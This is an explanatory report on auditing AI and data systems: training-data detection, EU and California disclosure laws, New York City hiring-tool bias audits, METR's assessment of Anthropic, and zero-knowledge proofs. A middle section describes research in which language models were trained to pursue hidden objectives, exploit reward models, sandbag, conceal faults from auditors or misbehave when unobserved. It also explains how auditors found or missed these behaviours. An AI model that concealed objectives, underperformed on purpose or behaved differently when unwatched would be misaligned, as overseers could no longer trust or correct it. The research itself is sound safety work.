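The more recent *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of guarantee. Its procedure can be added to existing tests to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are wrong. If the limit is 5 percent and the test flags 1,000 books, no more than about 50 of them should be wrong on average. That might help a large group of authors, but one author would not know whether her book was among the 50. The paper also reports a limit on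 the average rate at which the procedure flags texts that were not in the training data. For a commercial model, the objection from Zhang and colleagues still applies, because an average over other texts does not give the error rate for the one in dispute.

### Extraction and planted markers

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a work. One is verbatim extraction, in which the tester gets the model to reproduce a long passage of the work. A model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of distinctive prose by chance, so the tester doesn't need to train another model for comparison. The prompt should be short or random-looking, so that the model can't have copied the passage from it.

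The planted marker, or canary, requires preparation. Before publishing an article, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to its code, where hardly anyone but a crawler will read it. Later it asks how predictable the model finds that number compared with others. For any given model, at most k of the possible numbers can rank in the top k. Since the site chose its number at random and nobody else repeated it, a model that never saw the article has at most this chance of ranking it there:

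```
false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible markers)
```

If the site compares the real number with 999 other random numbers and the real one ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. Weak signals can also add up. If 20 articles carry separate markers and every marker ranks in the top half, the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also uses green words more often, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a signal with confidence when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. One author's share of a large model's training data would be thousands of times smaller than that.

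| Test | What it needs | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's loss on the text | The model finds the text unusually predictable | The false-positive rate is unknown |
| Verbatim extraction | The ability to prompt the model | The passage was very probably in the training data | The passage may have come from a quotation, and many works can't be extracted |
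| Planted marker | A marker added before collection, and the model's loss on it | A text with the marker was in the training data | It is too late for works already published, and cleaning may delete the marker |

These weaknesses would have mattered in *Bartz*. Anthropic's cleaning step removed headers, footers and page numbers, where a marker would be easy to place. Alsup assumed that the underlying models had memorised books almost word for word, but noted that separate software filtered what Claude showed to users. If someone had tried and failed to extract a novel from Claude, the filter might have been the reason. If they had extracted a famous paragraph, it might have come from a book review rather than the book itself.

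Even a perfect test would not have answered the question that went to trial, because a model trained on a scan of *The Lost Night* would have learned the same words as one trained on a pirated file. A publisher could help identify the source by putting a different marker in each edition. If a test detected the e-book's marker, the training copy probably did not come from a scan of the print edition. But this would not show whether the developer had paid for the e-book, and no test of a model can detect a file that the developer kept in its library but never used for training.

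### What the EU requires developers to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a mandatory template in July 2025, with three parts:

1. General information covers the provider, the model, the types of data and their approximate size.
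2. The list of sources covers large public datasets by name, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, data from users, and synthetic data. For scraping, the provider also describes its crawlers and the period of collection.
3. The section on processing covers how the provider respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content.

A provider has to list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

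The gardener whose page on pear trees lost its licence could look for her domain in such a list. If a developer had scraped a million domains, the list would name 100,000 of them, and a site with a few pages would almost certainly not be included. She therefore could not tell from its absence whether the developer had scraped her page. If her page was on a large blogging platform, she might find the platform's domain, but she still would not know whether the crawler had copied it from there.

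Named datasets pose a similar difficulty for a novelist because their contents change. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains why some books appear in *The Atlantic*'s searchable copy of LibGen but not on the settlement list. The magazine compiled its copy in March 2025, but Anthropic had downloaded its files by August 2022. Other books are missing because they failed the registration tests. An author who saw only the name "LibGen" in a summary would need the date or version of the download to check whether it included her book.

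The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Act's recitals, the AI Office should not check the training data for copyright compliance work by work. The regulator can object to an empty field much more easily than it can discover that a developer omitted a pirate library.

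### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since 2022 and offer to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve items. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the developer collected and first used the data.

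| What a rights holder wants to know | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer scrape my website? | Answered only if the domain is large enough to be listed | Answered only if the developer names the site as a source |
| Was my book in the data? | Only if a named dataset contains it | The developer must say whether the data includes copyrighted works, but not which ones |
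| Did the developer pay for its data? | Whether it has licences from rights holders, by type of content | Whether it bought or licensed datasets |
| Where did this particular copy come from? | Not answered | Not answered |

A developer could truthfully answer most of the California questions with a word or short phrase, such as "yes", "some" or "publicly available information from the internet". The law does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it contains no penalty of its own. But it does require some answer from the developers that earned no points in the transparency index for describing their data.

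Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law took its property by forcing it to publish its list of datasets, which it called a trade secret, that the law compelled it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. The first two arguments are hard to reconcile with the third, since a summary vague enough to satisfy the law would probably reveal little to a competitor.

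The EU and California disclosure laws would not necessarily have exposed the conduct that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Both laws cover data used to train the systems developers offer, while the settlement was about downloading and keeping books. If Anthropic's statement about its released models is true, an accurate EU summary for Claude would not mention LibGen or PiLiMi. California's law covers datasets used in a system's "development", which might include Anthropic's experiments comparing different selections of books, but a developer could dispute that reading.

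On the settlement's website, authors can search by title or ISBN to find out whether their books are on the list. Neither law requires such a search tool. A developer could offer one for its training data without publishing the whole list, although a competitor could send it thousands of queries to work out what the list contains.

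## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

The EU and California disclosure laws require developers to describe their training data, but nobody has to check the description. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants, and employers must post the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

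The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. As with the home-loan claim, an auditor can do this by counting, without any explanation of the model.

### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

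Two employers could therefore use the same résumé-scoring program and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between a test and an interview, but not to one that counts all three equally.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a material financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product.

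The employer must then post a summary on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

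### The impact ratio

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which extends the ratio from the home-loan example to any number of groups:

```
selection rate = people selected / people who applied
impact ratio   = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group
```

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men for interviews. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

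Under the four-fifths rule, US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool in the example would have had to select 240 women to satisfy the rule. This is a rule of thumb for deciding when to look more closely, and courts can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.80 or find none when it is below.

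Compared with the home-loan claim, the city law supplies a metric but no decision rule, because it sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a poor result. The employer in the example could publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

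Federal pressure to act on a low ratio may also be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports on a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal results contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

For tools that score people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cutoff, so the audit can hide differences in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and they are 80 men and 20 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's, but the published audit would still show an impact ratio of 1.00.

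### Why a missing report proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

The search does not show that the 95 percent of employers without a report broke the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't meet the definition. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have posted a report that was so hard to find that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered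 a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

To resolve the uncertainty, an outsider would need to know which software each employer uses and how much weight the employer gives its output. The law doesn't require employers to publish this information or explain why they consider themselves exempt.

In a companion study, several auditors also told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This may be rational, because a full year of maximum daily fines comes to $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratios as evidence could cost far more. This incentive would also help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80, when some auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that figure.

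The sample consisted of employers likely to hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. But a longer search didn't find many more reports. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. For the 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 follow-ups from 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

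In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This share is higher than in the earlier count partly because it is a share of audits, not of ratios, and each audit contains many ratios. The city's sample audit has 23. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about 42 percent of audits of that size would contain at least one.

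### What the published figures rest on

Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to guess it. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown, a group's selection rate must lie between these limits:

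```
selected / (applied + x)   ≤   true rate   ≤   (selected + x) / (applied + x)
```

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The city's sample audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, so we can apply the formula to its figures, keeping the most selected group's rate fixed, as Gerchick and colleagues do.

| Group | Selected | Published ratio | Possible range |
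|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American applicants | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

The result for women stays above 0.80 even in the worst case. For the other two groups, we can't tell from the records whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

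Another difficulty is that auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.50. The vendor's other customers together select 570 of 1,900 men and 570 of 1,900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.97, which the first employer may publish as long as it gave the auditor its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

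If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the city sets no standard for it. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about equal for every group whatever the tool does, so such an audit does not test the tool.

These problems leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the law as its main example because the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the tool, what other evidence to collect or how to interpret that evidence.

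### The Comptroller's review and a more active agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

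The staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The comparison shows that the department checked published audits poorly, but it does not cover employers that published none, because all 32 companies were already known to have published an audit.

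The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That isn't very reassuring from an agency that waited for complaints and didn't receive most of the test calls. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better checks of published audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to bar the department from starting its own investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

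The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026 Levine set out a plan for regulating AI that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff could catch faulty audits, but the department would have to ask employers what software they use and how in order to find unpublished ones.

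### What a good ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether a tool identifies qualified women as reliably as qualified men. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees.

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A video-interview program might give low scores to people with a speech impairment, or a résumé filter might reject older applicants, without affecting any published figure.

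In a small group, one person can change the ratio substantially. In the city's sample audit, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and these women made up far less than that. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, auditors had omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Omitting an unreliable ratio is statistically reasonable, but people in these groups then learn nothing from the audit. Combining several years of data would make the ratios more reliable.

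A rejected applicant doesn't learn much either. Even if the ratio were 0.67, one of the 800 rejected women could not tell from it whether she would have got an interview as a man, or which part of her application counted against her. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, but the law gives her no right to the reasons for her rejection, a right that refused loan applicants in the US do have.

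### Testing the software from outside

Auditors can learn more from outputs if they choose the inputs themselves. Penn Engineering quotes Metaxa, who worked on *Auditing the Audits*, describing AI audits as "systematically probing" a system and measuring its outputs. A Local Law 144 audit usually involves no probing because it counts decisions the tool has already made.

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a man's or a woman's first name. Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which résumés to pass on to a recruiter, and an auditor runs 500 pairs through it:

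| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Model passes on both | 100 |
| Model passes on neither | 340 |
| Model passes on only the man | 45 |
| Model passes on only the woman | 15 |

The man succeeds in 145 pairs and the woman in 115, so the ratio is 0.79. The evidence that the names mattered comes from the 60 pairs with different outcomes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some pairs would differ by chance, but those differences would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman. By chance alone, a split at least as uneven as the observed 45 to 15 would happen about once in 7,400 such tests. Since nothing else in the résumés differed, the auditor can conclude that the names affected the decisions.

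Impact ratios can't establish a cause as paired tests can, because real male and female applicants differ in more than their names. But they can reveal unequal effects that paired tests miss. Suppose the model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. Both résumés in a pair have the same gap, so the paired test finds no difference. If more women than men have taken time off to care for children, the model will still select a smaller share of women, and their impact ratio will fall.

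Paired tests of a language model take little effort if the auditor can query it directly. The results apply to that model with the instructions used in the test, but an employer's system may add its own instructions and cutoffs. Testing the employer's whole process requires sending in fictitious applications, which takes up recruiters' time. The students in Cornell's study did not apply for any jobs.

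Hiring can also be unequal before anyone applies, for example if a website shows an advertisement for a well-paid job mostly to men. Local Law 144 doesn't cover software that finds potential candidates or invites them to apply. Auditors can study this stage with simulated users, automated accounts with invented profiles. If two accounts that differ only in their stated sex repeatedly see different advertisements, the auditor has good evidence that the website responds to sex. However, simulated users lack the years of browsing that shape what a real person sees.

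Volunteers fill that gap by recording the advertisements they see and donating the records to researchers. Diakopoulos considers such data more realistic than data from simulated users, and therefore harder for a company to dismiss. But the auditor has less control, since male and female volunteers will also differ in age, occupation and browsing habits, and volunteers may not be typical users. Donated records can show that women saw fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs, and auditors can then use simulated accounts to test whether their sex was the reason.

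## Finding a hidden objective in a language model, and the access auditors need

A hiring audit tests for a difference the auditor has already named, such as one between men and women, but an auditor of a language model may not know what kind of fault to look for. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game that tests how well auditors do in this position. One group trained a language model to pursue an undisclosed objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was by examining the model.

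The objective involved reward models, which score another model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model in the game had 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes containing chocolate. Its objective was to exploit these supposed biases. The group then trained it further to keep this objective secret.

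Suppose an auditor asks the model for a tomato soup recipe and the recipe includes chocolate. She may notice the odd ingredient, but no real reward model has this preference, so she has no reason to connect the chocolate to reward models. The model doesn't disclose its objective if she asks about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) concludes that outside reviewers cannot detect the exploitation from outputs alone.

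### How three of the four teams found it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams identified the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

The data helped because it included documents describing the false beliefs. An auditor who searched it for unusual topics could read about the supposed preferences in plain English. Teams also used interpretability features, the labelled patterns of internal activity described earlier for Claude's arithmetic. If a feature related to reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor can form a hypothesis and test it with further prompts. A third approach was to test the model's behaviour, for example by having it write the user's next message instead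 of its own reply. The model learned to hide its objective when answering as an assistant, and it may reveal more when writing as somebody else.

The result supports giving auditors training data, but only weakly, because the one team that failed might also have been less skilled or less lucky. Even if all four teams had worked under identical conditions, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 percent. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden objective at all.

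The game probably also made data searches look more effective than they would be on a real model. Its designers had planted the objective through text that described it, but a real model could learn a bad habit from data that never mentions the habit. In subliminal learning, for instance, a model acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

Researchers have since hidden more than one kind of fault in models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models, some trained to sandbag, or perform below their real ability on tests. The paper reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. But only one team did the auditing, and it couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers, so the experiment gives no reliable detection rate.

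### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective from the Marks game in 13 percent of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When a second process pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic's researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

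Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using two different methods. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

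The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor sends messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, and the model has to continue it | 51.6% |
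| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's internal values to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the middle three tools. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering, which requires white-box access, hurt the audits because steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

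The other white-box tools were also weaker than the best black-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three or four percentage points in models with the stronger training. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, with an average success rate of 22.2 percent across all tools.

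These results are evidence against the idea that more access always helps. They are weaker evidence about access to training data, which mattered most to the human teams, because none of the tools searched it. The AI auditor also made poor use of the information it received. In one case, interpretability features pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue that the model cheated to pass software tests, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. The best "black-box" tools also need control over the raw text a model receives, which ordinary customers of a chat service often don't have.

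Allowing ten guesses is generous, since up to nine can be wrong without affecting the score. A company given ten guesses by its auditor would want to know which one to believe. False alarms can be common. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), AI auditors examined models with planted preferences for owls or Fanta. In roughly a quarter of the sessions, they reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. If each session has a 25 percent chance of producing that report and the sessions are independent, someone who runs ten and believes every report has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of raising this false alarm.

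### Training a model to see what it already does

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up under this handicap, while one that has to learn it from nothing should struggle. The auditor measures this with a ratio:

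```
R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the parameters)
    / (behaviour score after training all of them)
```

Kane and colleagues tried the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The model showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, although a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered it. With 5 percent of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in the model.

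They also trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but the new test separated all five pairs. The test stops working if too small or too large a fraction of the parameters can change.

The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour to know which examples to train on, but she doesn't need to know what triggers it. She also needs a baseline, such as a similar model believed to be clean. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A developer could offer the method through an online training service without handing over the weights, which would make it easier to allow than most white-box methods.

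### The case for deeper access, and the objections

Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box access before these experiments. They point out that choosing inputs is difficult and that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. With the weights, she can test the model without the filter. She can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is far more efficient than trial and error. Further training can bring out abilities the model has but does not normally show. Documents and training data help her trace a fault to the decision that caused it and choose better tests.

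The experiments support part of this. Access to training data seems to have decided the outcome of the Marks game, and Kane and colleagues found differences that prompting missed. But AuditBench suggests that access to the internals helps only an auditor who has good tools and knows how to use them. Casper and colleagues' more modest recommendation, that auditors should always report what access they had, holds either way, because finding no hidden objective means much less when the auditor could only chat with the model.

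Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than "direct access to source code", a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. The security concern is more serious, and Brundage and colleagues accept that publishing some details of a company's safeguards could help criminals get around them.

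A company can, however, give an auditor access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. She might instead work in a secure room at the company, under a contract that makes her liable for leaks. These measures protect the company's secrets from carelessness or theft by the auditor, but leave open how much of her evidence she may publish.

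### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That problem arose in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster AI research could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

METR's staff spent about eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

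The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Its growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the analyst's choices mattered at least as much as statistical noise. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic had given a lower figure in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's public risk report described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic said the overall speed-up plausibly did exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

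The difference bears on a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on in its February report provided little evidence about the overall risk.

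Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

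| Claim | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report put the speed-up below 2 | The wording of the report |
| The private version was less sure | Only what METR was allowed to disclose about it |
| Models are improving about twice as fast | METR's published reasoning, but not most of the strongest evidence |
| AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration | That METR calls this a guess, and the part of its reasoning it could publish |
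| Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence | METR's table, and Anthropic's stated reason |

The central claim is therefore undecidable for a reader, in Zhao's sense, though METR's table at least describes the missing records. The reader has to decide how far to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. METR's willingness to criticise the August report is a good sign. But Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome news of fast progress, so the conclusion was not plainly against the company's interests.

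Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, according to METR. It says its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

### Grading how much an audit can assure

Readers could judge such reports more easily if auditors graded them on a common scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, which reflects the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They recommend this level as a minimum for all developers near the frontier. At level 2, the auditor sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers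 to reach this level soon.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important. METR's assessment fell far short of that, even though METR had unusually deep access. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, on two questions, for eleven weeks.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while outsiders see a summary. The public still wouldn't see redacted evidence under the scale, but someone with authority could compare the two versions. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, which would give readers a reason to trust a summary they can't check.

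### Proving that a model passed a test without showing it

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without trusting the auditor or seeing the secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply such proofs to AI audits. In their notation, the company proves that it knows a secret w for which

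```
C(x, w) = y
```

For the invented lender, x could be a set of test applications, w the model's parameters and y the result "women's approval rate divided by men's is at least 0.80". C is the whole test written as additions and multiplications. Steps that don't fit this form, such as the max(0, …) in a neural network, are handled with a lookup table. The lender also publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that identifies the model without revealing it. C checks that w matches this commitment, so the lender can't pass the test with one model and claim the result for another.

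The proof works by turning a long calculation into polynomials that the verifier can check at a single point. Here is a calculation with only two steps:

```
step 1:  2 × 3 = 6
step 2:  4 × 5 = 20

a(x) = 2x         (equals 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2)
b(x) = 2x + 1     (equals 3 and 5)
c(x) = 14x − 8    (equals 6 and 20)

a(x) · b(x) − c(x) = 4 · (x − 1) · (x − 2)
```

Both multiplications are right only if a·b − c is zero at x = 1 and at x = 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) must divide it exactly. The lender commits to its polynomials, including the factor 4. The verifier then picks a random point, say 10, and learns that a is 20, b is 21 and c is 132. She checks that 20 × 21 − 132 and 4 × 9 × 8 both equal 288.

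If the lender had falsely claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, c(x) would be 15x − 9. At x = 10 the left side would be 279, and the check would fail. This false version would pass only at x = 1. Real proofs choose the point from a range so large that a cheat has practically no chance of passing by luck, even with millions of steps. They also mix in random numbers so that the values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the model.

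Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less computing but gives a weaker guarantee. It still took about 22 seconds per token with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, so an answer of 300 tokens would take almost two hours. They conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits on demand better than constant checking.

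A company can also save work by proving only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it secretly uses a different model for 1 percent of requests. A check of 300 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one answer from the other model.

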